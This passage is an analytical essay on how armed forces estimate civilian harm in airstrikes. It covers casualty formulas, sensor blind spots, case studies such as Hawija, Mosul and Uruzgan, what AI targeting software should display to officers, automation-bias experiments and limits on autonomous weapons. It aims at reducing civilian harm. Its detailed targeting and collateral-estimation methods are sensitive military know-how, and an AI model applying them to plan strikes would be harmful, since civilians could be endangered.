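Analysts first draw an area around the target, using a radius large enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. If they find nothing civilian inside it, they call the risk low and stop. Otherwise they try the smaller radius of a particular weapon, and then a still smaller radius that comes with tighter restrictions on how the crew may use that weapon. For people in the open, the radius is the distance at which an unprotected person who is standing has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious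 wound. For buildings, the radius depends on the type of construction, because most deaths indoors happen when the structure collapses.

If a civilian building still lies inside the smallest radius, analysts estimate casualties. They look up the number of people per 1,000 square feet in a table that covers homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other buildings, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Then they calculate:

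casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, and for a building it depends mainly on the distance from the explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon would affect 1,200 square feet of a house, and the table lists 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 5 at night. The affected area would then hold an estimated 2.4 people by day and 6 at night. Analysts multiply these figures by the casualty factor and round up, so a factor of 0.25 gives 1 casualty by day and 2 at night, and a factor of 1 gives 3 and 6.

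Under the 2015 instruction, staff compared these figures with a cutoff that senior leaders had set for the operation. If only the night figure exceeded it, the attack could go ahead by day. If every figure exceeded it, the secretary of defense or the president had to approve the attack, unless they had delegated that power. Defense Daily reports that the United States removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch objected that without one, nothing forces a command to discuss how much civilian harm it will accept. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process was rigorous. But with a cutoff, staff may treat any number below it as acceptable, although two deaths can be excessive if the target has little military value.

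When time is short, aircrew or the soldiers directing them may make a quick verbal estimate instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that increases the risk.

### What the estimate leaves out

The instruction acknowledges that its estimates leave out people walking or driving past whose presence analysts cannot predict. The estimates also exclude secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off fuel or ammunition at the target, and assume that weapons work as designed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimates "perishable" and require analysts to warn the commander if they have no image less than 90 days old.

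In 1999 a NATO pilot launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia without knowing that a train was about to cross. The bomb hit the train. Seeing the bridge still standing, the pilot fired again and hit the train a second time. Ten people died. *'Mistakes' in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts that the committee reviewing the case for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal disagreed about whether the second shot was reckless. The pilot may have reasonably assumed the bridge was empty when launching the first bomb, but that assumption was out of date by the time of the second.

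The population tables have a different weakness, because they describe normal life, which war disrupts. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out that families may hide in buildings during heavy fighting, and that nobody corrects the models against the results of actual strikes.

Several of these gaps occurred together in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. Planners expected no civilian deaths from a night attack on a car-bomb factory and listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. The military did not know that displaced people who could not afford rent were living around the industrial district. The strike set off the explosives and killed as many as 70 civilians. The Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that staff had "spent hours working and reworking this target" to get an estimate that would allow the strike. According to Hathaway and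 Khan, reworking targets in this way was standard practice in the war against the Islamic State.

### Why an empty picture proves little

Suppose, in an invented example, that 40 percent of courtyards contain civilians. The sensors detect civilians in 70 percent of those courtyards and never detect people who are not there. Among 1,000 courtyards, 400 contain civilians, and the sensors detect them in 280 and miss them in 120. The other 600 courtyards are empty, so 720 look empty, but 120 of those, or 17 percent, contain civilians.

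Indoors the sensors do much worse. If they reveal civilians only 20 percent of the time, they miss them in 320 of 400 occupied houses. Then 920 houses look empty, and 35 percent of them have people inside. The search has reduced the chance of civilians only from 40 percent to 35. In general, if q is the chance beforehand and d is the detection rate, the chance that remains after a clear view is:

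q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

A second look helps if it can reveal something the first could not. If a second, independent pass with a 70 percent detection rate found no one, the chance that civilians were in the courtyard would fall from 17 percent to about 6 percent. But a family in a basement can't be seen on any pass, so hours of video may add almost nothing. In Raqqa, Syria, a coalition airstrike destroyed a five-story building with families sheltering in the basement and killed at least 32 people, including 20 children. A week later, another strike killed 27 civilians in a nearby building, many of them relatives of the first victims, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022).

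An army's own instructions can make an empty street even less informative. During the war against the Islamic State, the coalition and its partners told civilians to shelter at home, which made it more likely that a house had people in it and less likely that a camera would show them. If the prior chance that civilians are inside rises to 80 percent and the chance of detecting them falls to 10 percent, there is still a 78 percent chance that they are inside when the camera shows no one.

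Planners often looked only briefly for civilians. The coalition recorded one minute of video before and after a 2017 strike on a suspected headquarters in Tabqa, Syria. A later review found that this strike and others the same day had killed ten civilians.

Analysts can see civilians and still wrongly assume they will be gone when a strike happens. In March 2016, surveillance video showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul. Planners classified the children as "transient" and chose to bomb at night to spare them. One participant in the target meeting disagreed, citing local customs about where children may play to argue that they lived in or near the compound. If they did, night was the worst time to attack because they would be home. The strike went ahead, and The New York Times later found that it had killed 21 civilians from one family.

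### Estimating occupancy from phones

In Gaza, Israel's military has tried to estimate how many people are at home without seeing them. Just Security reports that the military divides the territory into 620 sectors, each covering several city blocks. An automatic system estimates the number of active phones in each sector from the signals that reach cell towers. The military compares phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of residents remain. Officers assume that the people in each building left at the same rate as their neighbors.

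An estimate of the number of civilians in a sector can be right in total but wrong for every building. Suppose four apartment buildings each had 40 residents before the war and phone use has fallen by three-quarters. Officers would expect 10 people in each building. But if everyone who stayed has moved into the building with the best basement, that building contains 40 people and the other three are empty. The total may be wrong too, because phones also go offline when batteries run out or towers fail, and young children do not carry them.

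+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* reports that two intelligence officers noticed the army was bombing homes and killing families while recording the homes as empty or nearly empty. One blamed "a bunch of incredibly crappy algorithms." The officers' accounts do not show how often this happened, but one would expect such errors from applying an average for several blocks to a single home.

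A limit on casualties gives little protection if the estimate of how many civilians are present is wrong. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that on October 7, 2023, Israel's military leadership issued an order letting mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. In the invented example, a strike on the crowded building would fall within that limit because the estimate is 10 civilians, but it would actually endanger 40.

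Phone data could still be useful for deciding to hold fire, though a lack of signals is a weak reason to attack. An active phone in a building the army has recorded as empty is a good reason to check again.

### How identification error enters proportionality

An error about the target also distorts the count of civilians. Suppose a strike on a car with four occupants would be expected to kill one bystander. If the car is military, the strike kills one civilian. If it is civilian, the strike kills five civilians and gains nothing. If p is the chance that the car is military, then:

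expected civilian deaths = 1 + 4(1 − p)

expected advantage = p × the advantage of destroying a military car

| Chance that the car is military | Expected civilian deaths | Expected share of the advantage | Deaths per full advantage gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 60% | 4.3 |

When the chance that the car is military falls from 90 percent to 60, the average number of civilian deaths for each military car destroyed almost triples. At 90 percent, nine strikes in ten would destroy a military car and kill the bystander, and the tenth would kill five civilians without any military gain, for an average of 1.4 civilian deaths per strike.

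Civilians who may be present but undetected add to the expected deaths from a strike. Suppose the targeted car is beside a house where a family of six may be sheltering, and the strike would kill everyone inside. If poor sensors leave a 35 percent chance that the family is there, that adds 2.1 expected deaths (0.35 × 6), which a planner would leave out by recording the house as empty.

A lawyer could object that the calculation mixes the rules of distinction and proportionality, because the attacker has to decide whether the target is lawful before weighing incidental harm. If the four people in the car are civilians, the attack is directed at them, so the harm to them is not incidental. A commander who could trade doubt about the car against its value might justify attacking a car that was probably full of civilians, as long as the suspected passenger was important enough. Schmitt's view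 that a more valuable target justifies accepting more doubt concerns whether the identification is good enough, not how to weigh incidental harm.

The objection is right about the law, so an expected value of this kind cannot authorize a strike. But the same factual error corrupts both judgments. An officer who accepts the label "military" for a family's car concludes that it is a lawful target, and then weighs one civilian death against the full advantage of destroying it. Because of the label, the officer leaves four people out of the civilian count and includes a military gain that does not exist, and so can weigh the figures carefully and still get the wrong answer.

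The American estimation procedure has the same weakness. Analysts must stop if nobody has positively identified the target, but a mistaken identification allows them to continue. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge in a footnote to their 2015 instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

Changing a target's label can allow a strike with more expected deaths. Hathaway and Khan describe a case in which planners were about to strike a house where they believed Islamic State fighters were sleeping, then saw three children on the roof. The next day, staff added the children to the casualty worksheet and reclassified the house as a weapons factory. That made it valuable enough to strike without approval from a higher authority, and the strike went ahead. Evidence may have supported the new label, but it raised the expected military advantage just after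 the expected harm had gone up.

Not every such error is unlawful. Hathaway and Khan cite Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, who argues that the law of war excuses an honest mistake of fact only if it is reasonable, since an attacker who makes an unreasonable mistake has failed to take feasible precautions. By that standard, what the commander knew about the sensors matters. A commander who knows that a camera cannot see indoors has little excuse for reading "no civilians seen" as "no civilians present."

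### How civilians come to harm

Between 2006 and 2008, international forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties, but incidents kept rising. CNA analyzed the incidents and found that about half the time, the people whom forces had attacked as the enemy were themselves civilians. The forces had assumed that civilians were dying because they were close to real targets. More precise weapons do not prevent deaths caused by mistaking civilians for the enemy. Commanders then changed their rules on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. CNA had helped design those changes, so it was partly judging its own advice.

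CNA has since studied about 2,000 incidents in several wars, which its *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts into 12 pathways to harm, including mistaking ordinary behavior for a threat, confusing one vehicle with another and failing to notice people moving into the area. In most of the cases Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the people who decided to attack expected no civilian harm. If that is typical, most of these deaths came from wrong information rather than from a decision to accept them, and a wiser commander with the same information would have prevented few of them.

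Azmat Khan sued the military and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian harm from airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The New York Times examined these records, and reporters visited many of the strike sites. The table uses figures from Hathaway and Khan. The causes it lists can overlap.

| Cause | In the military's records | At the sites the Times visited |
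|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Civilians not detected | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Civilian entered after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | Not given |

Reporters could fully investigate only the 35 sites where they found both the exact point of impact and witnesses, so the sites are not a random sample. But the difference between the columns makes sense. The military learns of its mistake when someone walks into the picture after a weapon's release, because that person appears on the strike video, but the video doesn't show a family under the rubble of a house. Investigators who rely on the same cameras as the planners will tend to miss the same people. The military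 acknowledged harm to children in 27 percent of the incidents it accepted as credible, while reporters found it at 62 percent of the sites in their sample.

American officials went to the site in only one of the incidents in the records. In that incident, in March 2017, American forces bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers on the roof. The bomb set off explosives inside, and the building collapsed on at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors.

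The 4 percent in the military's records is far below the half that CNA found in Afghanistan. Part of the gap may be real, because fighters without uniforms on rural roads and at checkpoints are harder to identify than a headquarters building in a city. Part of it probably exists because investigators never learned that some targets were civilian.

*Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts*, by the American research institute RAND, looks at decisions made well before any particular strike. According to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022), RAND found that conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence were major causes of casualties in the 2017 battle. RAND did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war, and said the Pentagon had followed its own procedures. Washington Examiner's *US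 and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties* adds that RAND criticized the decision to encircle the city, and found that relying on air power with few ground troops shifted risk from soldiers to civilians. That reliance probably also left the coalition with fewer people close enough to learn who was in the basements.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

Warnings that civilians are present can fail even when the sensors work. On February 21, 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were fighting near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, while a Predator drone followed three vehicles on a road some distance away. The drone's crew, at an Air Force base in Nevada, concluded that the vehicles were carrying insurgents to the battle. Helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the convoy and killed up to 23 people.

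The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes them as students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, men hoping to find work in Iran, and families on their way to relatives or medical appointments.

Before the strike, people watching the video had seen two children near the vehicles, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. By the time this information reached the soldiers on the ground, the children were being described as adolescents or teenagers. That change affected the judgment of who was in the vehicles, because a small child suggests a family, while a teenage boy can fit the theory that a vehicle is carrying fighters. It also affected the estimate of civilian harm, which leaves out any teenager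 the crew counts as a fighter.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike, wrote that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale also found fault beyond the drone crew, and CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths* reports that the order to attack rested partly on commanders' own flawed analysis. A better camera would have given them a clearer picture of the children, but they already had a report of children and had discounted it.

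### What machines can add

Software can keep watching parts of an image that people neglect. Lewis and Ilachinski note that drone operators often zoom in on the target just before firing and so lose sight of anyone approaching. In Afghanistan, crews learned to switch to a wider view first. If a camera still covers the surroundings, software could watch them throughout and raise an alert when someone enters. In one Mosul strike on an important target at a funeral, both aircraft had zoomed in on the target, and two civilians died. The military's assessment recommended an additional aircraft for a wider view. Software also needs surveillance drones to record the video it searches, and there were not enough of them during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

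An alert also has to come early enough for the crew to cancel the attack or steer the weapon away. In the Uruzgan case, an alert would have helped little if the crew could have dismissed it as easily as they dismissed the report of children.

Lewis and Ilachinski also propose software that compares the image used for a collateral damage estimate with a newer one and points out changes, such as extra cars outside a house. Software could also warn when a drone has switched to following a different vehicle. Maps of hospitals, aid offices and water systems could balance assessments that now tend to record threats and leave out civilian sites. Software could also look for protective emblems such as the red cross.

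There is little public evidence for these tools. Australia's armed forces have tried emblem recognition in field experiments, and Lewis and Ilachinski say the results showed it was useful. Lewis and Ilachinski also checked their wider set of proposals on paper against the 2021 Kabul strike, and concluded that AI might have helped to prevent it. That is plausible, because evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the missile hit, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, and seven of the ten dead were children. The general who reviewed the strike had weeks to study the video, while the staff had only hours. But a tool chosen to fit a known mistake will look good when tested against that mistake. A fair test would include many videos without children, to count the false alarms that might lead a crew to ignore the alerts.

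Developers are already promoting such software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, one says that it gives targeting officers better data and leaves the decision to them. Whether the data are better depends heavily on how often the software misses people indoors. Armed forces could measure this by placing volunteers in houses on a training ground, at different hours and in different rooms, and counting how often a staff using the software calls an occupied house empty. They would have to report that figure separately from results for people outdoors, who are much easier to detect.

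Exercises cannot show how families behave under bombardment, so armed forces also need to compare their estimates with what happened in real strikes. Defense Daily reports an argument that this could help commanders as well as civilians, because correcting estimates that are too high would lift needless restrictions, and correcting those that are too low would reveal the danger. The comparison requires somebody to find out who was in the building, usually by going there or asking the neighbors. If analysts check only the strike video, they will record many of the people they missed as absent, and software trained on those records will learn to miss such people too.

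## What the machine must tell the person who decides

When decision-support software mistakes a water tanker for a launcher or misses a family in a basement, the mistake does harm only if a person acts on it, as SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, points out. The officer who approves the strike may be the last person able to stop it, but can catch the mistake only if something on the screen reveals it. International talks have produced little guidance on what the screen should show. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS calls for states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" for autonomous weapons but doesn't list what those interfaces should display. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, is more specific and requires every recommendation to carry a justification that the officer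 can trace to the data sources the software used.

### Seven things an identification should carry

To judge whether a label is right instead of approving it blindly, an officer needs at least the seven items in the table. Each item bears on a legal question and can expose a particular kind of error.

| Item | Legal question it serves | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The raw images or recordings | Has the attacker done everything feasible to verify the target? | A label that the image does not support |
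| Other explanations | Is there enough doubt to presume that the target is civilian? | A water tanker labeled as a launcher |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Is the attacker reasonably certain? | A high score that is often wrong in this region |
| Age and origin of each input | Is the target a military objective now? | A school that used to be part of a base, or one report counted twice |
| What nobody observed | How much civilian harm should the attacker expect? | People indoors, or a switch of vehicles under trees |
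| Resemblance to the training data | Is it reasonable to rely on this software here? | A local vehicle the software has never met |
| Human dissent | Should someone suspend the attack and check again? | A mistake that somebody has already noticed |

Alternative explanations are the hardest information for the machine to supply. A classifier can only rank the categories its developers gave it, so if "water tanker" is not among them, the software will never suggest one. An analyst has to add possibilities from outside the list. When nobody does, the result is what War on the Rocks (2026) calls a "triage trap", in which the software has already filtered out the competing hypotheses and the commander sees a single "best" target. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends.

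Software can measure how similar a new image is to its training images and display the closest matches. If the five closest matches to a truck in a green valley are all photographs of one launcher in a desert, the officer has good reason to distrust a high score, but this check would not catch a good decoy.

Staff, as well as software, can lose or change an objection. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab left a note that never reached the target database, and in Uruzgan a report of children had become a report of teenagers by the time it reached the soldiers. An objection should therefore stay attached to the target, in its original words, until a named person has answered it.

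### One truck, two displays

Suppose an officer has to decide at 12:05 whether to attack the truck beside the barn. One display reads "Hostile, 93%". A second display uses the same software and video.

| Item | What the second display shows |
|---|---|
| Label | Missile launcher, score 0.93; owner unknown |
| Images | Three frames from 11:40, just before the truck drove under some trees |
| Other explanations | Water tanker, fuel truck |
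| Uncertainty | In local tests, 93% of reports with this score were right. After a tracking gap this long, the software resumed on the right vehicle 70% of the time |
| Age and origin | The label rests on video 25 minutes old. An informant reported a launcher in the district 19 hours ago |
| Not observed | The truck for six minutes under the trees, its rear since then, and the inside of the barn and the nearest house |
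| Training data | Many launchers, few tankers, none of them from this region |
| Dissent | Analyst at 11:52: people are carrying buckets to the truck |

If the officer requires 90 percent certainty, the first display appears to meet the standard. The second display shows that the 93 percent score belongs to the truck that drove under the trees, and that there is a 70 percent chance this is the same truck. If hardly any other truck on the road is a launcher, the chance that this one is a launcher is about 65 percent (0.93 × 0.70). The buckets reduce that to about 16 percent if villagers are ten times as likely to carry buckets to some other truck as to a launcher.

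The officer probably wouldn't do this calculation and wouldn't need to. The tracking gap and the buckets are reason enough to send the drone to look at the rear of the truck. If that view shows a missile, the officer has much better grounds for approving the strike than the first display provided.

An officer can check the label "missile launcher" against a picture, but not the label "hostile", because no picture shows that the object belongs to the enemy or that attacking it may be lawful.

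### How people use a machine's advice

Experiments can test whether officers would make good use of the second display. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

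Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. They deferred more to the human when the adviser was extensively tested, and more to the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. People with a little background in AI were more easily swayed by it than those with almost none or a great deal. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice rounds with no time limit, which is close to guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

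*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the original sample who had attended university. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent of answers right and the comparison group got 52 percent. When the AI gave wrong advice about one of the easier images, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the comparison group. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test the cause.

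Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not change their answer, and judging by the number of trials, this appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

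Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The tested adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, though the cadets' response is sensible in general. A notice on the display that the software has passed its tests can therefore raise the officer's trust without providing any information about the truck.

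Labels can also have no measurable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 video clips each. The cadets had to decide whether to fire a simulated remote weapon at a person approaching friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to their choices. In one set of clips, cadets made the right choice much less often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, so correct labels could have helped a lot. But the researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves. An experiment with 81 people could also have missed a modest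 effect.

The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that more detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, and according to the abstract, explanations led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

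This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will defer to a machine just because it is a machine. But people can be willing to approve a target and still be wrong about it, so explanations that lead them to approve more of the software's targets help only if those targets are correct. Comparing software with human sources also cannot show whether people trust both too much. Shereshevsky warns against relying on a single study. An officer who used Lavender described superiors shouting for more targets, and the study's participants did not face that pressure.

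### When more disclosure makes things worse

The US Army has studied how much software should disclose about its reasoning. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. RoboLeader was right 66 percent of the time, according to *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, and participants had to recognize and reject its wrong suggestions.

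In the first experiment, participants had information only about the route they were on. Access to RoboLeader's reasons made them less complacent. When the researchers added information that made the situation more ambiguous, participants became more complacent and performed worse, and their trust matched the program's reliability less well. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency. When the researchers added the ambiguous information, participants again performed worse, and they also made decisions faster.

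In the second experiment, people given extra information decided faster and did worse, perhaps because they gave up trying to interpret it. The display with the truck could have the same effect. "Informant report, 19 hours old" is ambiguous unless the officer knows how far a launcher usually moves in 19 hours. The display should therefore also state what each item implies, such as "too old to confirm this truck."

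Confident predictions can also make people try less hard, as they did in an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026). The best policy there was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. In targeting, this policy would leave nobody to catch the error if the AI confidently mistook a decoy for a real target.

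A better response is to have the analyst record an identification before the score appears. The aircraft experiments worked this way, and committing to an answer first may have helped participants resist bad advice. Reviewers should also have information that the software lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did.

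### Heat maps and written reasons

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for blind trust. The two common kinds for image recognition are heat maps and written rationales.

A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer. If the color is on the barn and not the truck, something is wrong, perhaps because most launchers in the training images stood beside buildings. If the color is on the long cylinder at the back of the truck, the officer learns much less, because a water tanker also has a cylinder and the map doesn't show why the model classified this one as part of a launcher. Different methods measure influence in different ways, so they can produce different maps of the same image.

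A written rationale, such as "four axles and a raised launch tube", is easier to understand than a heat map but can mislead in a different way. A model can generate a plausible reason for a label that it, or another model, reached on other grounds. The truck may have the features described without those features having affected the label.

Engineers can test whether the software relied on the feature its rationale mentions by covering that feature and running the software again. Suppose covering the tube lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.91, while covering the barn lowers it to 0.40. The model was relying mainly on the barn, even though the rationale mentioned the tube. The test is imperfect because a picture with a gray patch is unlike the training images. Engineers should run it on many images before the software enters service, since nobody will have time to do so during a strike.

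Research is divided on whether explanations help people. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) report benefits in their titles, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) notes that the effects of explanations and uncertainty estimates are often mixed and inconsistent across studies. An explanation is probably most useful when checking it is quicker than repeating the whole identification. For example, an officer can check "raised launch tube" by looking at one spot in the picture, while "consistent with hostile activity" doesn't identify anything to check.

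Explanations don't make up for inaccurate software either. A US Army study found that a robot's reliability may matter more to people's trust than its reasoning (Army Research Laboratory, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, 2019).

### What a reviewer can check in 86 seconds

All seven items take time to read. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without breaks would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts, ten at a time, would have about 14 minutes per target. If two people had to check each target separately, that would fall to about 7 minutes.

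The table gives rough estimates of what a trained reviewer could do in each period.

| Time per target | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| 86 seconds | Look at the current image and read the label, the dates and any objection |
| 7 minutes | Also compare an older image and consult a map and the no-strike list |
| 14 minutes | Also consider other explanations and trace one report to its source |
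| 29 minutes | Also watch some of the video and call the analyst |

None of these periods is long enough to learn a person's routine or find out who is sleeping in a basement. Staff have to do that work before the target reaches the reviewer. They can do much of it before a war begins, and many first-day targets come from lists prepared in advance, so a target can get more than 86 seconds of attention in total. The time limit is more serious for targets that software finds during the fighting.

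Wolf distinguishes two ways a person can catch a false target. In a "human plausibility test", the reviewer looks at the proposed target, and perhaps some of the underlying data, and judges whether it looks right. The second way is to check the target against evidence the software has not used. A reviewer with 86 seconds can do little more than the first. Wolf also doubts that anyone could retrace the software's whole classification, particularly in the time military operations usually allow.

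Reviewers could catch many more mistakes if they had more time and independent evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. If hurried reviewers catch 10 percent of the mistakes, 90 remain. If reviewers with half an hour and independent evidence catch 60 percent, 40 remain. These rates are invented, and an armed force would have to measure its own.

A commander can also let the time a proper review takes limit the number of strikes. At half an hour per target, ten reviewers on duty at all times can review 480 targets a day. The law does not require anyone to attack every lawful target. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year while an AI system generates 50 a day, which is more than 180 times as many. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that armed forces used to show restraint partly because they lacked the capacity to attack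 everything the law allowed, and that this software weakens that restraint. Limiting strikes to the pace of proper review would restore some of it.

### Commanders have always relied on summaries

An experienced officer might object that no commander has ever worked this way. Commanders read a summary and trust the staff who wrote it, rather than listening to intercepted calls or studying every photograph themselves. If a commander may rely on an analyst's sentence, it seems arbitrary to demand seven items from a machine that may be more accurate.

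The objection is right about commanders, who should not each have to repeat the staff's work. But a commander can ask an analyst what else the truck might be, and the analyst may remember the buckets. Intelligence staff have also long graded reports by the reliability of the source. A score of 93 percent comes with no way to ask about alternatives and no grade for reliability unless somebody builds them into the system.

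Readers of a summary may also not know that software produced it. The NZ Herald reports that several Israeli intelligence officers had long worried that machine-learning tools concealed underlying flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived. Leaders who think an analyst has weighed the evidence will have little reason to check.

Summaries from people have a poor record too. The Vincennes's captain acted on a mistaken spoken report that the airliner was descending, and the planners of the Belgrade strike assumed that the CIA had verified the building. The seven items would have helped in both cases, so there is a good argument for requiring human analysts to provide them too.

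The commander can still have a summary, as long as someone on the staff has examined all seven items and has the authority to stop the strike. The summary should name that person, give the time spent on the review, and include any unanswered objection in full. For the truck, a summary that the commander can read in ten seconds could be "Possible launcher, about 65 percent before counting the analyst's objection; lost for six minutes; people carrying buckets to it; second look available in four minutes."

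## Limiting where and for how long a weapon may act alone

An officer who doubts a label on a screen can send the drone back for another look, but cannot do so after releasing an autonomous weapon. One solution is to confine the weapon to an area and a period that the officer can judge in advance. For example, if civilians have not used a road for weeks, a weapon released there for ten minutes only has to detect a truck, because the officer has already made the targeting judgment for every vehicle that might come along.

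This division of work is appealing because limits on area and time are much easier to program than an understanding of the situation. But it works only as long as nothing happens within those limits that the officer did not foresee.

### When the attack begins

The main legal duties apply to an "attack," which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, because the weapon may strike hours after an officer activates it, whereas a soldier with a rifle decides and fires almost at once.

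The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, because people have to make the legal assessments and the weapon can strike without anyone's involvement after activation. The ICRC also points to the 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report with the ICRC, adds that activation "directly endangers" anyone in the area who fits the target profile, even before the sensors detect them.

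On a rival view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, so the duty to verify the target would arise when no person was involved. That is a good reason to prefer the ICRC's reading, though states have not agreed on it.

In the ICRC's view, the officer's duty to judge every possible strike in advance includes accounting for any reasonably foreseeable change after activation. If an officer could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a weapon meant for troop carriers, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate. SIPRI (2023) considers it well established that the law limits reliance on autonomous weapons, but notes that states and experts still debate what those limits are.

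### Three kinds of limit

The 2020 report sorts the possible limits into three kinds. An armed force can limit the weapon itself by restricting its target types, area, operating time and munitions, and by adding a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves the area. It can control the environment, for example by closing a stretch of sea to civilian ships or putting up fences and warning signs. It can also have people supervise the weapon, with enough time and knowledge of the situation to switch it off.

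Tightening one limit can partly make up for weakness in another. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, operators can't count on being able to supervise the weapon, so it needs a smaller area, a shorter operating time and a reliable fail-safe. Supervision also takes a lot of people. SIPRI cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for operating robots safely: one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people, so an army that adopted autonomy to save labor would be tempted to do without most of them.

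Experts at the workshop behind the report disagreed about whether better technology could one day make such limits unnecessary, but both sides accepted all three kinds of limit as a minimum.

### How armed forces limit existing weapons

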